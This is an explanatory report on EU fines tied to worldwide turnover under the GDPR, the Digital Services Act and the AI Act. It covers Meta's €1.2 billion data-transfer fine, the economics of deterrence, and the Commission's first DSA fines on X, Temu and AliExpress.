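# EU fines based on worldwide turnover: the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

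## How the fines work, and how Meta came to be fined €1.2 billion

A turnover-based fine has an upper limit that rises with the company's revenue. The law sets the limit as a percentage of worldwide turnover, either alone or alongside a fixed sum. Worldwide turnover is the company's total revenue from all countries in the financial year before the decision to fine it. Three European Union laws on digital technology set fines this way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets duties for online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that develop or use artificial intelligence.

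A fixed fine that would worry a small firm has almost no effect on a very large one. The largest amount in euros that the GDPR names is €20 million. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had revenue of $116.61 billion in 2022, according to *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2023), the decision in which Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the company. At that rate, Meta took in €20 million roughly every hundred minutes. Legislators could have set a higher amount, but one high enough for Meta would be useless as a limit on fines for a dental practice.

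The percentage comes from competition law. Regulation 17, which the member states adopted in 1962, let the European Commission fine companies in a cartel up to one million units of account (a forerunner of the euro) or 10% of their turnover in the preceding business year, whichever was higher. Regulation 1/2003, the present competition rule, keeps only the 10% limit. In a 1983 case about Pioneer hi-fi equipment, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the limit refers to a company's total turnover, not just its sales of the goods in question, because only the total gives even an approximate idea of the company's size.

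The three digital laws took over the percentage and gave it different values. Each value is a ceiling, the highest fine the law allows.

| Law | What the ceiling covers | Share of worldwide turnover | Fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Basic principles, people's rights over their data, transfers abroad, disobeying an order | 4% | €20 million |
| GDPR | Organisational duties such as security and record-keeping | 2% | €10 million |
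| DSA | The Act's duties for platforms and search engines | 6% | none |
| DSA | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% | none |
| AI Act | Prohibited AI practices only | 7% | €35 million |
| AI Act | Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | 3% | €15 million |
| AI Act | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% | €15 million |
| AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | 1% | €7.5 million |

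When the law sets both a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount, the maximum fine is normally the higher of the two. For both GDPR tiers, and for the 7% and 3% tiers of the AI Act, the percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount normally sets the maximum.

The AI Act's most quoted figure, 7%, applies only to a short list of banned practices. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks. Their providers face fines of at most 3% of turnover for breaking the duties the Act places on them.

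### Whose turnover counts

Facebook's European users deal with an Irish company, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, and the Irish regulator fined that company. But the maximum fine was based on the whole group's revenue, because the GDPR uses the term "undertaking". It takes this term from competition law in recital 150, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles.

An undertaking is an economic unit that may contain several companies. According to the Data Protection Commission (DPC), companies belong to the same undertaking if one exercises decisive influence over how another behaves on the market. If a parent owns all the shares in a subsidiary, the EU courts presume that it has this influence unless the companies prove otherwise. A parent's turnover can count in the calculation even if the parent has never made a decision about data processing, as long as it directs the subsidiary's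 business in general. Without this rule, a group could limit its fines by putting its riskiest processing into a subsidiary with hardly any revenue.

But a recital does not bind as an article does, and companies contested the point. Meta told the DPC that using group turnover was an error of law. The DPC replied that it had no choice, because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities that settles their disputes, had instructed it to use group turnover.

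The Court of Justice has since sided with the EDPB. The Berlin data protection authority had fined Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. In December 2023 the Court ruled in that case that an authority may fine a company directly, without first finding that a particular manager was at fault, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent. It added that the maximum fine depends on the competition-law meaning of "undertaking".

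That left some doubt about how to set a fine below the maximum, which a much smaller case resolved. Danish prosecutors had charged ILVA, a furniture chain, with failing to delete the data of at least 350,000 former customers. They asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, taking into account the turnover of ILVA's parent group. The first court considered ILVA alone and imposed a fine of 100,000 kroner. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that group turnover determines the maximum fine, and that a court must also consider the whole undertaking when deciding whether the actual fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

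### From a ceiling to a sum

Authorities set each fine case by case, up to the maximum. Article 83 of the GDPR requires every fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and lists eleven factors for an authority to weigh when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. They include the gravity and duration of the breach, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, the kinds of data involved, earlier breaches and any financial gain.

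For years each national authority weighed these factors in its own way. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022* are meant to give them a common method, in five steps. The authority first identifies the conduct and the rules it broke. It then chooses a starting amount based on the seriousness of the breach and the size of the company. This amount is 0 to 10% of the ceiling for a breach of low seriousness, 10 to 20% for medium seriousness and 20 to 100% for high seriousness. Next, the authority raises or lowers the amount for the remaining aggravating and mitigating factors, counting each only once. It then checks that the result does not exceed the ceiling. Finally, it considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjusts it again if not.

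This method guides how authorities justify a fine more than it determines the amount. The top band covers four-fifths of the scale, so two authorities can agree that a breach is very serious and still start from amounts that differ by a factor of five. Either authority may still set a final fine below the band.

### The case against Meta

The dispute that led to the largest fine began in June 2013, when Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement companies then used to send data across the Atlantic. In July 2020 it struck down the successor, Privacy Shield, in a judgment known as *Schrems II*, because US surveillance law did not give Europeans protection essentially equivalent to what they had in the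 EU.

The Court still allowed data transfers under standard contractual clauses, which are model contracts between the sender and the recipient. Because these contracts do not bind governments, the sender had to examine each case and add safeguards wherever the clauses fell short.

Meta kept sending data under the clauses. The DPC opened an inquiry in August 2020, which Meta challenged in the Irish High Court, losing in May 2021. In July 2022 the DPC sent the other European authorities a draft decision, in which it concluded that the transfers broke Article 46(1) of the GDPR. US agencies could still demand users' data from Meta under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and nothing Meta had added to the clauses made up for this. The DPC proposed to order Meta to suspend the transfers, but did not propose a fine.

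*Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023), from the EDPB, gives the DPC's reasons for opposing a fine. The DPC thought the consequences of suspension would be so heavy that adding a fine would have no meaningful deterrent effect. It also argued that a fine would be disproportionate, since Meta had made the transfers in good faith while the courts were still settling hard legal questions. Finally, a fine might discriminate against Meta, because authorities had found similar breaches by websites that used Google Analytics and had fined none of them.

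No authority disputed the finding of a breach, but those of Austria, France and Spain, and Hamburg's on behalf of all the German authorities, objected to the absence of a fine. They mainly argued that an order to suspend transfers applies only to the future and obliges a company to do only what the law already required. If that were the only sanction, a company would face no penalty for breaking the law until the order arrived. The German authorities predicted that "many managers might decide to just continue the transfer until they get caught".

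This seems to me-free reader the better argument.

(Correction: the line above is garbled and should read "Theirs seems the better argument.")

Meta replied that only the DPC could choose the remedy. The EDPB disagreed, saying that in a cross-border case the authorities must agree on remedies as well as breaches, and that the EDPB decides when they cannot. On 13 April 2023 it told the DPC to impose a fine but did not specify the sum. It required the DPC to take its starting amount from the top band, between 20% and 100% of the ceiling.

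The EDPB counted five of the eleven factors against Meta. The first was the scale and length of the breach, which had run since *Schrems II* and affected a very large number of people; Meta put Facebook's users in the European Economic Area at more than 255 million. Meta objected that US surveillance requests involved only about 0.00094% of accounts. The EDPB answered that people are affected when an agency could request their data, whether or not it does. On intent, the EDPB did not find that Meta had broken the law wilfully, because the company had taken some steps to comply, but it did find "at least" the highest degree of negligence. It also cited the sensitivity of some of the data and Meta's high degree of responsibility.

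The fifth factor was financial gain. Meta had argued that it could not offer Facebook in Europe without the transfers, and that suspending them would devastate its business. The EDPB inferred from this that a considerable part of Meta's European profits came from the breach.

The DPC then set the amount in its decision of 12 May 2023. It added one mitigating factor, the information that Meta gave users about the transfers, but gave it little weight. It reasoned that the factors together pointed to a fine "beyond the mid-range of the scale" set by the EDPB. It then reduced the fine to account for the cost to Meta of obeying the orders, proposed a range of €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion, and chose €1.2 billion.

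The fine was worth about $1.3 billion, according to JURIST's *Ireland issue €1.2B fine against Meta Ireland* (2023). Set against the $116.61 billion that Meta reported for 2022, the arithmetic is as follows:

- 4% of turnover, the ceiling, was $4.66 billion, or about €4.3 billion.
- The EDPB's starting range therefore ran from about €0.86 billion to €4.3 billion, with its midpoint near €2.6 billion.
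- The fine came to 1.1% of turnover, some four days' revenue, and to 28% of the ceiling.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the DPC's account. If "mid-range" means the midpoint, the fine stood above €2.6 billion before the reduction, and the reduction removed at least two-fifths of it. Yet the DPC described the reduction as equivalent to a mitigating factor of "moderate weight". Meta complained that it could not tell how the DPC had arrived at its range. The DPC answered that it must give reasons but need not enable a company to calculate its fine precisely. That may well be right in law, but it means that nobody outside the DPC can check the step that most affected the size of the fine.

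### What followed

The DPC announced the decision on 22 May 2023. Andrea Jelinek, then the EDPB's chair, called the fine "a strong signal" in the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). Meta had five months from notification to suspend future transfers, and six months to stop unlawfully processing and storing the European data already in the United States.

Meta did not have to stop the transfers. The European Commission had published a draft of a new EU-US agreement in December 2022, according to *Transfers to the US raise highest GDPR fine to date*, by the law firm Elvinger Hoss. It adopted the final version, the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023, about three months before the suspension was due. The framework gave companies that joined it a new legal basis for transfers.

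The DPC's original plan to rely on the suspension order without a fine would therefore have achieved very little. The order lost most of its force before it took effect, which left the fine as the main consequence. The discount also looks odd in hindsight, because the DPC had lowered the fine to account for the expense of suspension, and Meta seems to have escaped most of that expense.

Meta announced an appeal at once. It also asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decision, in a case that the law firm DAC Beachcroft lists as T-325/23. For almost three years it was unclear whether a company could bring such an action. The General Court had refused to hear one from WhatsApp in December 2022 because it considered that the EDPB's decision bound only the national authority and that the company should contest the final decision in the national courts. The Court of Justice reversed that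 order on 10 February 2026, according to its press release on *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). It held that an EDPB decision is open to challenge and concerns the company directly, and sent the case back to the General Court for a ruling on the merits.

The judgment could allow other stalled actions, including Meta's, to proceed, according to LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026). No ruling on the merits of Meta's action was known by early December 2026. In a comparable case in June 2026, the Irish High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok for data transfers to China but told the DPC to reconsider its order suspending them, as Stanciuc reported in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (2026). That ruling suggests Meta may struggle to escape a fine in Ireland, although its challenge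 to the EDPB's powers is a separate matter.

Meta's fine still appears to be the largest under the GDPR. The previous record was Amazon's €746 million fine, which Luxembourg imposed in 2021. Google's €403 million fine in September 2026 was the fourth-largest the DPC had imposed, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026).

Meta has not paid the fine. A DPC fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it, and companies had paid barely €20 million of the DPC's fines by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

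## Whether GDPR fines change what companies do

Economists usually judge a fine by a test from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. By this test, a fine deters a company if the gain from a breach, G, is less than the expected fine, which is the size of the fine, F, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, p.

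Suppose a company has worldwide turnover of €100 billion and can gain €2 billion by breaking a rule. The table shows the minimum probability of having to pay a fine that would deter the company.

| Fine | Amount | Deters if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Full 3% (AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models) | €3 billion | 67% |
| Full 4% (GDPR, upper tier) | €4 billion | 50% |
| Full 6% (DSA) | €6 billion | 33% |
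| Full 7% (AI Act, prohibited practices only) | €7 billion | 29% |
| 1% | €1 billion | cannot deter |

Meta's 2023 fine, at 1.1% of turnover, is closest to the last row. Even if the company in the example were certain to pay that share of its own turnover, it would still keep €0.9 billion of its gain.

The probability of paying a fine may also be lower than it first appears, because an authority has to discover the breach, carry the case through to a fine and then win in court. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the company pays only 34% of the time, and even the full fine of 4% of turnover is too small to deter the breach.

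Delay weakens the fine further, since the company can invest the money in the meantime. If it earns 8% a year and no interest runs on the fine, €4 billion due in nine years costs about €2 billion today. That only matches the gain, so a fine at the GDPR's ceiling would not deter this company even if payment were certain. A nine-year delay is plausible. The DPC fined Google in September 2026 for conduct that began in May 2018, and Google is now contesting the fine, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

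### Turnover and gain

Becker's test compares the fine with the offender's gain, whereas the EU laws tie the maximum fine to turnover. In *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (2013), Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo criticised this approach in competition law, arguing that revenue is a poor proxy for the gain. Fines tied to revenue fall hardest on companies with thin margins, and a cap tied to total revenue exposes a diversified group to a larger fine than a specialised firm that gained just as much.

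A fine set as a percentage of turnover can take a much larger share of profit from one company than from another. A supermarket chain with turnover of €100 billion and a 2% margin would lose two years' profit to the maximum GDPR fine of 4% of turnover. A software company with the same turnover and a 40% margin would lose about five weeks' profit.

Turnover has a practical advantage because it appears in audited accounts, while an authority has to estimate the gain and defend its estimate in court. Even in Meta's case, the EDPB did not quantify the gain. An authority can also take the gain into account when it sets a fine below the ceiling. The objection therefore matters most when the gain exceeds the ceiling, because then even the maximum fine cannot remove all of it.

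### The case that fines are a cost of doing business

By September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times. Most of the gap is due to Irish law. The DPC cannot collect a fine until any appeal is over. If the company does not appeal, the DPC must still ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine under section 143 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, and the court does so unless it sees good reason not to.

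Large companies appeal almost every fine. The fines in the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list of its decisions up to April 2026, total €4.04 billion. Of that, €4.02 billion is in fines on Meta's companies, TikTok and LinkedIn that are still under appeal. Most of the roughly €20 million collected came from one €17 million fine on Meta. The Circuit Court approved that fine in 2022 along with five others that nobody had challenged, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data watchdog to collect nearly €18m in GDPR-related fines*.

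These figures show that appeals are slow, but they don't show that companies will never pay. The DPC regards none of the fines as uncollectable and said that many depended on a WhatsApp case in the EU's highest court, according to Foxe's *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*. That is presumably the action revived in February 2026, so a ruling on the merits may be some way off. LinkedIn's appeal has also been slow. The DPC fined the company €310 million in October 2024, and two years later the parties were taking preliminary issues to the Supreme Court, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

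Similar delays occur outside Ireland. Amazon waited until March 2025 for Luxembourg's Administrative Tribunal to rule on its €746 million fine from 2021. The tribunal upheld the fine as the court of first instance, so Amazon could appeal again.

An unpaid fine still has some cost, because a company that makes a provision for it reports a lower profit that year, even though it still holds the cash. TikTok's Irish company has set aside more than €900 million for legal matters, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026). Its two fines from the DPC total €875 million.

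Only 1.3% of the cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to a calculation from EDPB statistics by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded. That figure is the wrong value for p, the probability of a fine for a serious breach, when the company is a large platform. It is too low because many complaints are minor or mistaken, but also too high because many breaches never lead to a complaint. For a company as closely watched as Meta, the probability is surely well above 1.3%.

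Critics also cite repeat fines against Meta's companies, but these do not show that Meta ignored earlier fines. The DPC's list has nine entries for the group, adding up to €2.85 billion. The DPC had opened all the inquiries behind those fines before August 2021, when it first fined a company in the group, so the later fines mostly reflect a backlog of cases.

France offers a fairer test of whether fines change conduct. Its authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100 million over cookies in 2020, €150 million in 2021 and €325 million in September 2025. Each fine concerned a somewhat different practice. The last also covered advertisements placed between emails, and rested on French cookie and marketing rules rather than the GDPR, according to the EDPB's *French SA*. After the CNIL threatened a charge of €100,000 a day in its 2021 decision, Google added a button that lets users reject all cookies.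 Google seems to have corrected what the CNIL objected to, without becoming cautious enough to avoid the next fine.

#### Google's €403 million

The DPC opened its inquiry into Google in February 2020, after complaints from consumer organisations, and examined how three features had handled location data since May 2018. It found, among other things, that Google had processed some of the data unlawfully and kept it too long, and gave the company six months to comply (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated" (ABC News, *Google hit with $463 million fine for EU location data rule breach*, 2026). If that is right, the fine came too late to change those policies and could only deter Google and others from future breaches.

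Proton, which competes with Google in email and other services, calculated that Google's parent company could cover the fine in 55 hours, according to TechRadar's *Google will pay off its new €403M GDPR fine*. This comparison measures the fine against everything the company earns, but applying Becker's test requires knowing the extra profit that Google made by handling location data unlawfully for about twenty months. Nobody has published an estimate of that profit, so the fine may have been far below it or well above it.

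#### Italy's €805 million

In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Meta €805 million. Since 2023 Facebook's Android app had offered to suggest photos and videos from the user's phone for posting. The Garante found that the app got access through a single, general permission and that the feature was switched on by default. It also found that about 20 million Italians were affected.

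Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Meta under Article 122 of Italy's Privacy Code rather than the GDPR. That article implements the EU's older ePrivacy directive and protects information stored on a person's device, according to imgpress' *Facebook* (2026). Meta argued that the case belonged to the Irish authority. The Garante answered that the ePrivacy rules have no "one-stop shop", the GDPR arrangement that gives the lead to one country's regulator. The Garante could therefore act alone, and it imposed the fine sixteen months after starting its investigation.

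Italy's Privacy Code applies the GDPR's ceiling of 4% of worldwide turnover to breaches of its Article 122. The fine was about 0.47% of Meta's turnover, roughly an eighth of the maximum. It is better evidence than the Irish list that deterrence failed, because Meta introduced the feature after the DPC had already fined its companies more than €1 billion. The Garante counted a 2019 decision against Meta and the company's poor cooperation as aggravating factors.

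### Evidence that companies respond

The strongest numbers on the other side come from the stock market. Ford, Al-Nemrat, Ghorashi and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms*, examined 25 announcements of fines on listed companies. They used an event study, which predicts how a share would have moved with the rest of the market and treats any difference from that prediction as the effect of the news. Share prices fell by about 1% on average, relative to the prediction, within three days. In almost every case the loss in market value was far larger than the fine. For a company worth €500 billion, a 1% fall is a loss of €5 billion, more than four times the largest GDPR fine.

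If managers care about the share price, Becker's test should count the loss in share value as well as the fine, and deterrence looks much stronger. But the study covers only 25 events, and its three-day window is too short to show whether prices recovered. Investors may also have been reacting less to the fine itself than to the prospect that customers would leave or that the authority would end a profitable practice. The loss in share value falls on shareholders, and the study did not examine whether companies went on to treat personal data differently.

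noyb put that question to people inside companies. It surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals and published the results in January 2024. About two-thirds said that a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and about six in ten said the same of fines on other organisations. That second answer matters, since deterrence depends on companies that have not yet paid anything. Yet 74% also thought that an authority inspecting an average company would find relevant violations. The respondents are well placed to know, but their influence at work grows with enforcement, and noyb itself campaigns for more fines. The survey records what they expect managers to do, which may differ from what managers would do.

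Studies of companies' actual behaviour find clear changes after the GDPR took effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after the law took effect, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared European companies with similar American ones and found that the European companies stored 26% less data two years after the law took effect.

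Neither result isolates the effect of fines. The GDPR introduced new duties, new rights for users and the 4% ceiling at the same time, amid wide publicity, and any of these could have caused the change. Fines that companies had already received are unlikely to explain it, because websites reacted in May 2018, before any authority had imposed a large one. Fear of future fines could explain the reaction, and would also fit what happened later. By the end of 2018, overall use of suppliers had returned to its earlier level, but use of advertising suppliers, the group that regulators were watching most closely, remained lower. This suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered, but it doesn't show whether companies were responding to the prospect of a fine or of an order.

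A convincing study would compare how fined companies and similar unfined companies handled data after the fine. This is hard because authorities do not choose their targets at random, and a well-publicised fine also alarms the companies in the comparison group.

### Orders to change a practice

TikTok's dispute with the DPC is a rare case that shows how a company values an order against a fine. In April 2025 the DPC decided to fine TikTok €530 million for letting staff in China view European users' data without proving that the data was adequately protected there. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok put its losses from the order at $3 billion, about five times the fine, according to The Irish Times' *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told* (2025). TikTok had an incentive to give the court a high figure, but Stanciuc also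 described the suspension as the part that TikTok cared about commercially.

Under Irish law, an appeal automatically puts the fine on hold, but the order stays in force unless a court suspends it, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The High Court granted TikTok a suspension in November 2025 because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok nearly impossible to quantify, according to Reuters. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026 but set a demanding test for future requests. A company must normally show a strong case, meaning a ground of appeal that is likely to succeed, according to Matheson's *Raising the bar*.

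The High Court then upheld the DPC's findings of breach against TikTok, but in June 2026 it cancelled the DPC's order and sent the matter back to the regulator. The DPC had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's new privacy measures made no difference, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). The court confirmed that the DPC was entitled to fine TikTok but left the amount for a further judgment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026) dealt with the fines on 30 June. TikTok may therefore owe a different sum from the €530 million the DPC imposed.

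Orders that took effect have changed practices that unpaid fines had not. In December 2022 the DPC fined Meta €390 million for relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for personalised advertising, and ordered it to comply within three months. Meta appealed against the fine, which the DPC still listed as unpaid in April 2026, but changed its legal ground in April 2023. Norway's authority rejected the new ground too, temporarily banned the practice and charged Meta one million kroner a day. The EDPB extended the ban across the European Economic Area in October, and in November Meta began asking users either to consent or to pay for a version without advertisements. Privacy campaigners dislike that choice, but it was a real change to the product within a year of the order.

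OpenAI changed ChatGPT in Italy before the country's data protection authority, the Garante, had fined the company. In March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

Orders work less well on a company with little to lose in Europe than on Meta or OpenAI, which had European customers they wanted to keep. In October 2022 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting images of people in France. Clearview is an American firm that builds a face-recognition database from photos on the internet. It sent no proof that it had obeyed, so in 2023 the CNIL demanded another €5.2 million in periodic penalty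 payments, which build up each day a company disobeys an order. Clearview had no office in the EU, and the CNIL had little means of making it pay.

### The new time limits

The EU has tried to shorten the wait for both orders and fines by setting deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases in Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. The Google inquiry took six and a half years to reach a final decision. The DPC opened a smaller inquiry into Tinder in January 2020 and closed it with an €11 million fine in November 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

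Faster inquiries should raise the expected fine a little and, more usefully, let regulators issue an order while the practice is still going on. But the regulation sets no deadlines for the courts, where most of the DPC's fines are now pending. The DPC took 23 months to produce its draft decision on Meta's transfers, which would have met the extended limit, but the case has spent longer than that in the courts.

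## The first fines under the Digital Services Act: X, Temu and AliExpress

GDPR cases move slowly partly because one national authority leads each of them. Under the DSA, the European Commission handles the largest services itself. It designates platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people, about 10% of the EU population, use each month, then supervises, investigates and fines their owners. Companies can challenge its decisions directly in the EU's General Court. National authorities deal with smaller services.

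The DSA caps fines at 6% of worldwide turnover, with no fixed amount as an alternative, so a service with many users and little revenue could face a low ceiling. The choice of whose turnover to count therefore matters even more than under the GDPR.

### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission usually begins by asking a company for information. If it suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and then issue preliminary findings, which set out its case. The company may read the file and reply, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. The Commission can adopt a final decision, with a fine and orders to change the service, only after that.

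A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding, as the law professor Steve Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). Breaking a binding commitment can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta avoided a fine in November 2026 by committing to simplify the reporting of illegal posts, which had taken up to 20 clicks, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). Commitments settle only the matters they cover, so the Commission could still issue preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements three days later, as reported in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

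The Commission had fined three companies by early December 2026, and no fine later than AliExpress's was known.

| Company | Fine | Breach | Time from formal proceedings to fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million, December 2025 | Deceptive checkmarks, poor advertising archive, obstruction of researchers | 24 months | At most 6% of X Holdings' turnover; wider group unknown |
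| Temu | €200 million, May 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment | 19 months | About 0.4% |
| AliExpress | €550 million, July 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment and failure to reduce risks | 28 months | 0.4% to 0.5% |

Even the slowest of these cases took well under half the time that the DPC needed to fine Google.

### X's three breaches

Twitter used to put a blue checkmark on accounts whose identity it had confirmed. After Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X, anyone who paid for a subscription could get one. The Commission found that X deceived users by keeping the familiar design while weakening the checks behind it. X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account, according to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026).

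The second breach concerned the public archive of advertisements that the DSA requires. X's search tool made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one. In a French study, the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users. X also obstructed researchers who wanted public data to study the platform's risks, and had rejected 95.8% of their applications by May 2024.

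The *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) set a separate fine for each breach: €45 million for the checkmarks, €35 million for the archive and €40 million for the treatment of researchers. The Commission considered the deception of users "particularly serious" and the other two breaches serious. All three had lasted at least 27 months, which it classed as a medium duration. It found no aggravating circumstances and one mitigating factor, the novelty of the law.

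The Commission did not show how it got from these factors to the three sums. Data protection authorities have the EDPB's starting ranges for fines, but the Commission had no DSA guidelines to apply to X. It relied instead on competition case law, which requires it to identify the factors it considered but not to set out a calculation. It listed ways X could have profited, including subscriptions and fees charged to researchers, but did not estimate the profit, so its claim that €120 million was enough to deter X is hard to test.

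### Whose turnover counts when one person controls several companies

The Commission addressed its decision to X's Irish company, two American holding companies above it, and Musk personally. X Holdings owns the Irish company, X.AI Holdings owns X Holdings, and Musk was the majority shareholder of X.AI Holdings. All four are jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can demand the whole sum from any of them.

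X argued that only the Irish company's turnover should count. The Commission rejected this because the DSA takes its definition of turnover from the EU's merger rules, which add up the sales of companies under common control. The Commission also relied on the competition-law meaning of "undertaking" that the Court of Justice had applied to the GDPR in the ILVA case. On this view, the maximum fine was 6% of the turnover of the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk".

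The Commission did not know the size of that turnover. X supplied a figure only for X Holdings, which is redacted in the released text, and gave none for X.AI Holdings or for Musk's businesses as a whole. The Commission answered that even the three fines together did not exceed 6% of X Holdings' turnover. The fines total €120 million, which implies that X Holdings' turnover in 2024 was at least €2 billion.

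The Commission also interpreted the ceiling as applying to each breach separately, so three breaches could in principle cost a company up to 18% of its turnover. X's fine was far below that if the turnover of Musk's other companies counts.

Which companies those are could matter a great deal in a future case. The test in the merger rules is who owns more than half the capital, holds more than half the votes, can appoint most of the board or has the right to manage the business. SpaceX would seem to qualify because Musk held most of the votes. Tesla's status is less clear because he owned only a minority of its shares.

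### Temu and AliExpress

The Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, over its 2024 risk assessment, a report that very large platforms must write on the dangers their services create. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). An independent organisation bought products from Temu for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could choke a child. Temu had also not properly considered how its recommendations and influencer programme might spread illegal products.

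AliExpress, owned by the Chinese group Alibaba, breached two duties by failing to assess the risk of illegal products properly and failing to do enough to reduce it. Counterfeit clothing, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks after being flagged, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). AliExpress did not enforce its own penalties against bad sellers, and its recommendation system promoted illegal products to shoppers. The second breach may help explain why its fine was so much larger than Temu's.

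The Commission did not announce either group's turnover, so the shares in the table are based on published accounts. Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, had revenue of about $54 billion in 2024, and Alibaba had about $137 billion in the year to March 2025. The shares are approximate because the law uses the financial year after these in each case. Both fines were less than a tenth of the ceiling, and a smaller share of turnover than Meta's 1.1% under the GDPR.

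Alibaba's revenue was about 2.5 times PDD's, and its fine was 2.75 times as large, so the two fines look almost proportional to turnover, though this may be a coincidence. When the Commission fined X, officials said they had based the amount on the nature of the breaches, not on total turnover, according to Eunews (2025).

### The daily penalty

The Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments on a company that disobeys a decision. Article 76 of the DSA limits each day's penalty to 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the preceding financial year. In that phrase, "average daily" could apply only to income or to turnover as well.

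A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion has an average daily turnover of €100 million. If the limit is 5% of average daily turnover, the company could owe up to €5 million a day. If it is 5% of annual turnover, the company could owe about €1.8 billion a day, which would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days.

Peers reads the limit as 5% of annual turnover per day, while Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) gives it as 5% of daily turnover. The Commission left the question open in its decision on X, where it repeated the Act's wording and set no daily amount.

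Legislators almost certainly meant the lower figure. Article 52 of the same Act, which limits the daily penalties that national authorities can impose, refers to average daily worldwide turnover. So does the competition regulation that, according to the Commission, the DSA's rules on fines draw on. Under the higher figure, one day's delay could also cost nearly as much as the maximum fine for the breach itself, which would be strange.

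Even €5 million a day is a serious threat. At that rate, the penalty would exceed X's entire fine in 25 days.

### What the companies did next

X, Musk and X.AI Holdings brought three actions in the General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X argues that the Commission violated its right to due process and showed signs of prosecutorial bias, according to ADF International (2026), a legal advocacy group that supports the case.

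The Commission required X to pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee within three months of receiving the decision, even if it appealed. In Ireland, X could simply postpone payment by appealing. It is not clear which option X chose. Both reduce the benefit of delay, and a guarantee also protects the Commission if X later cannot pay.

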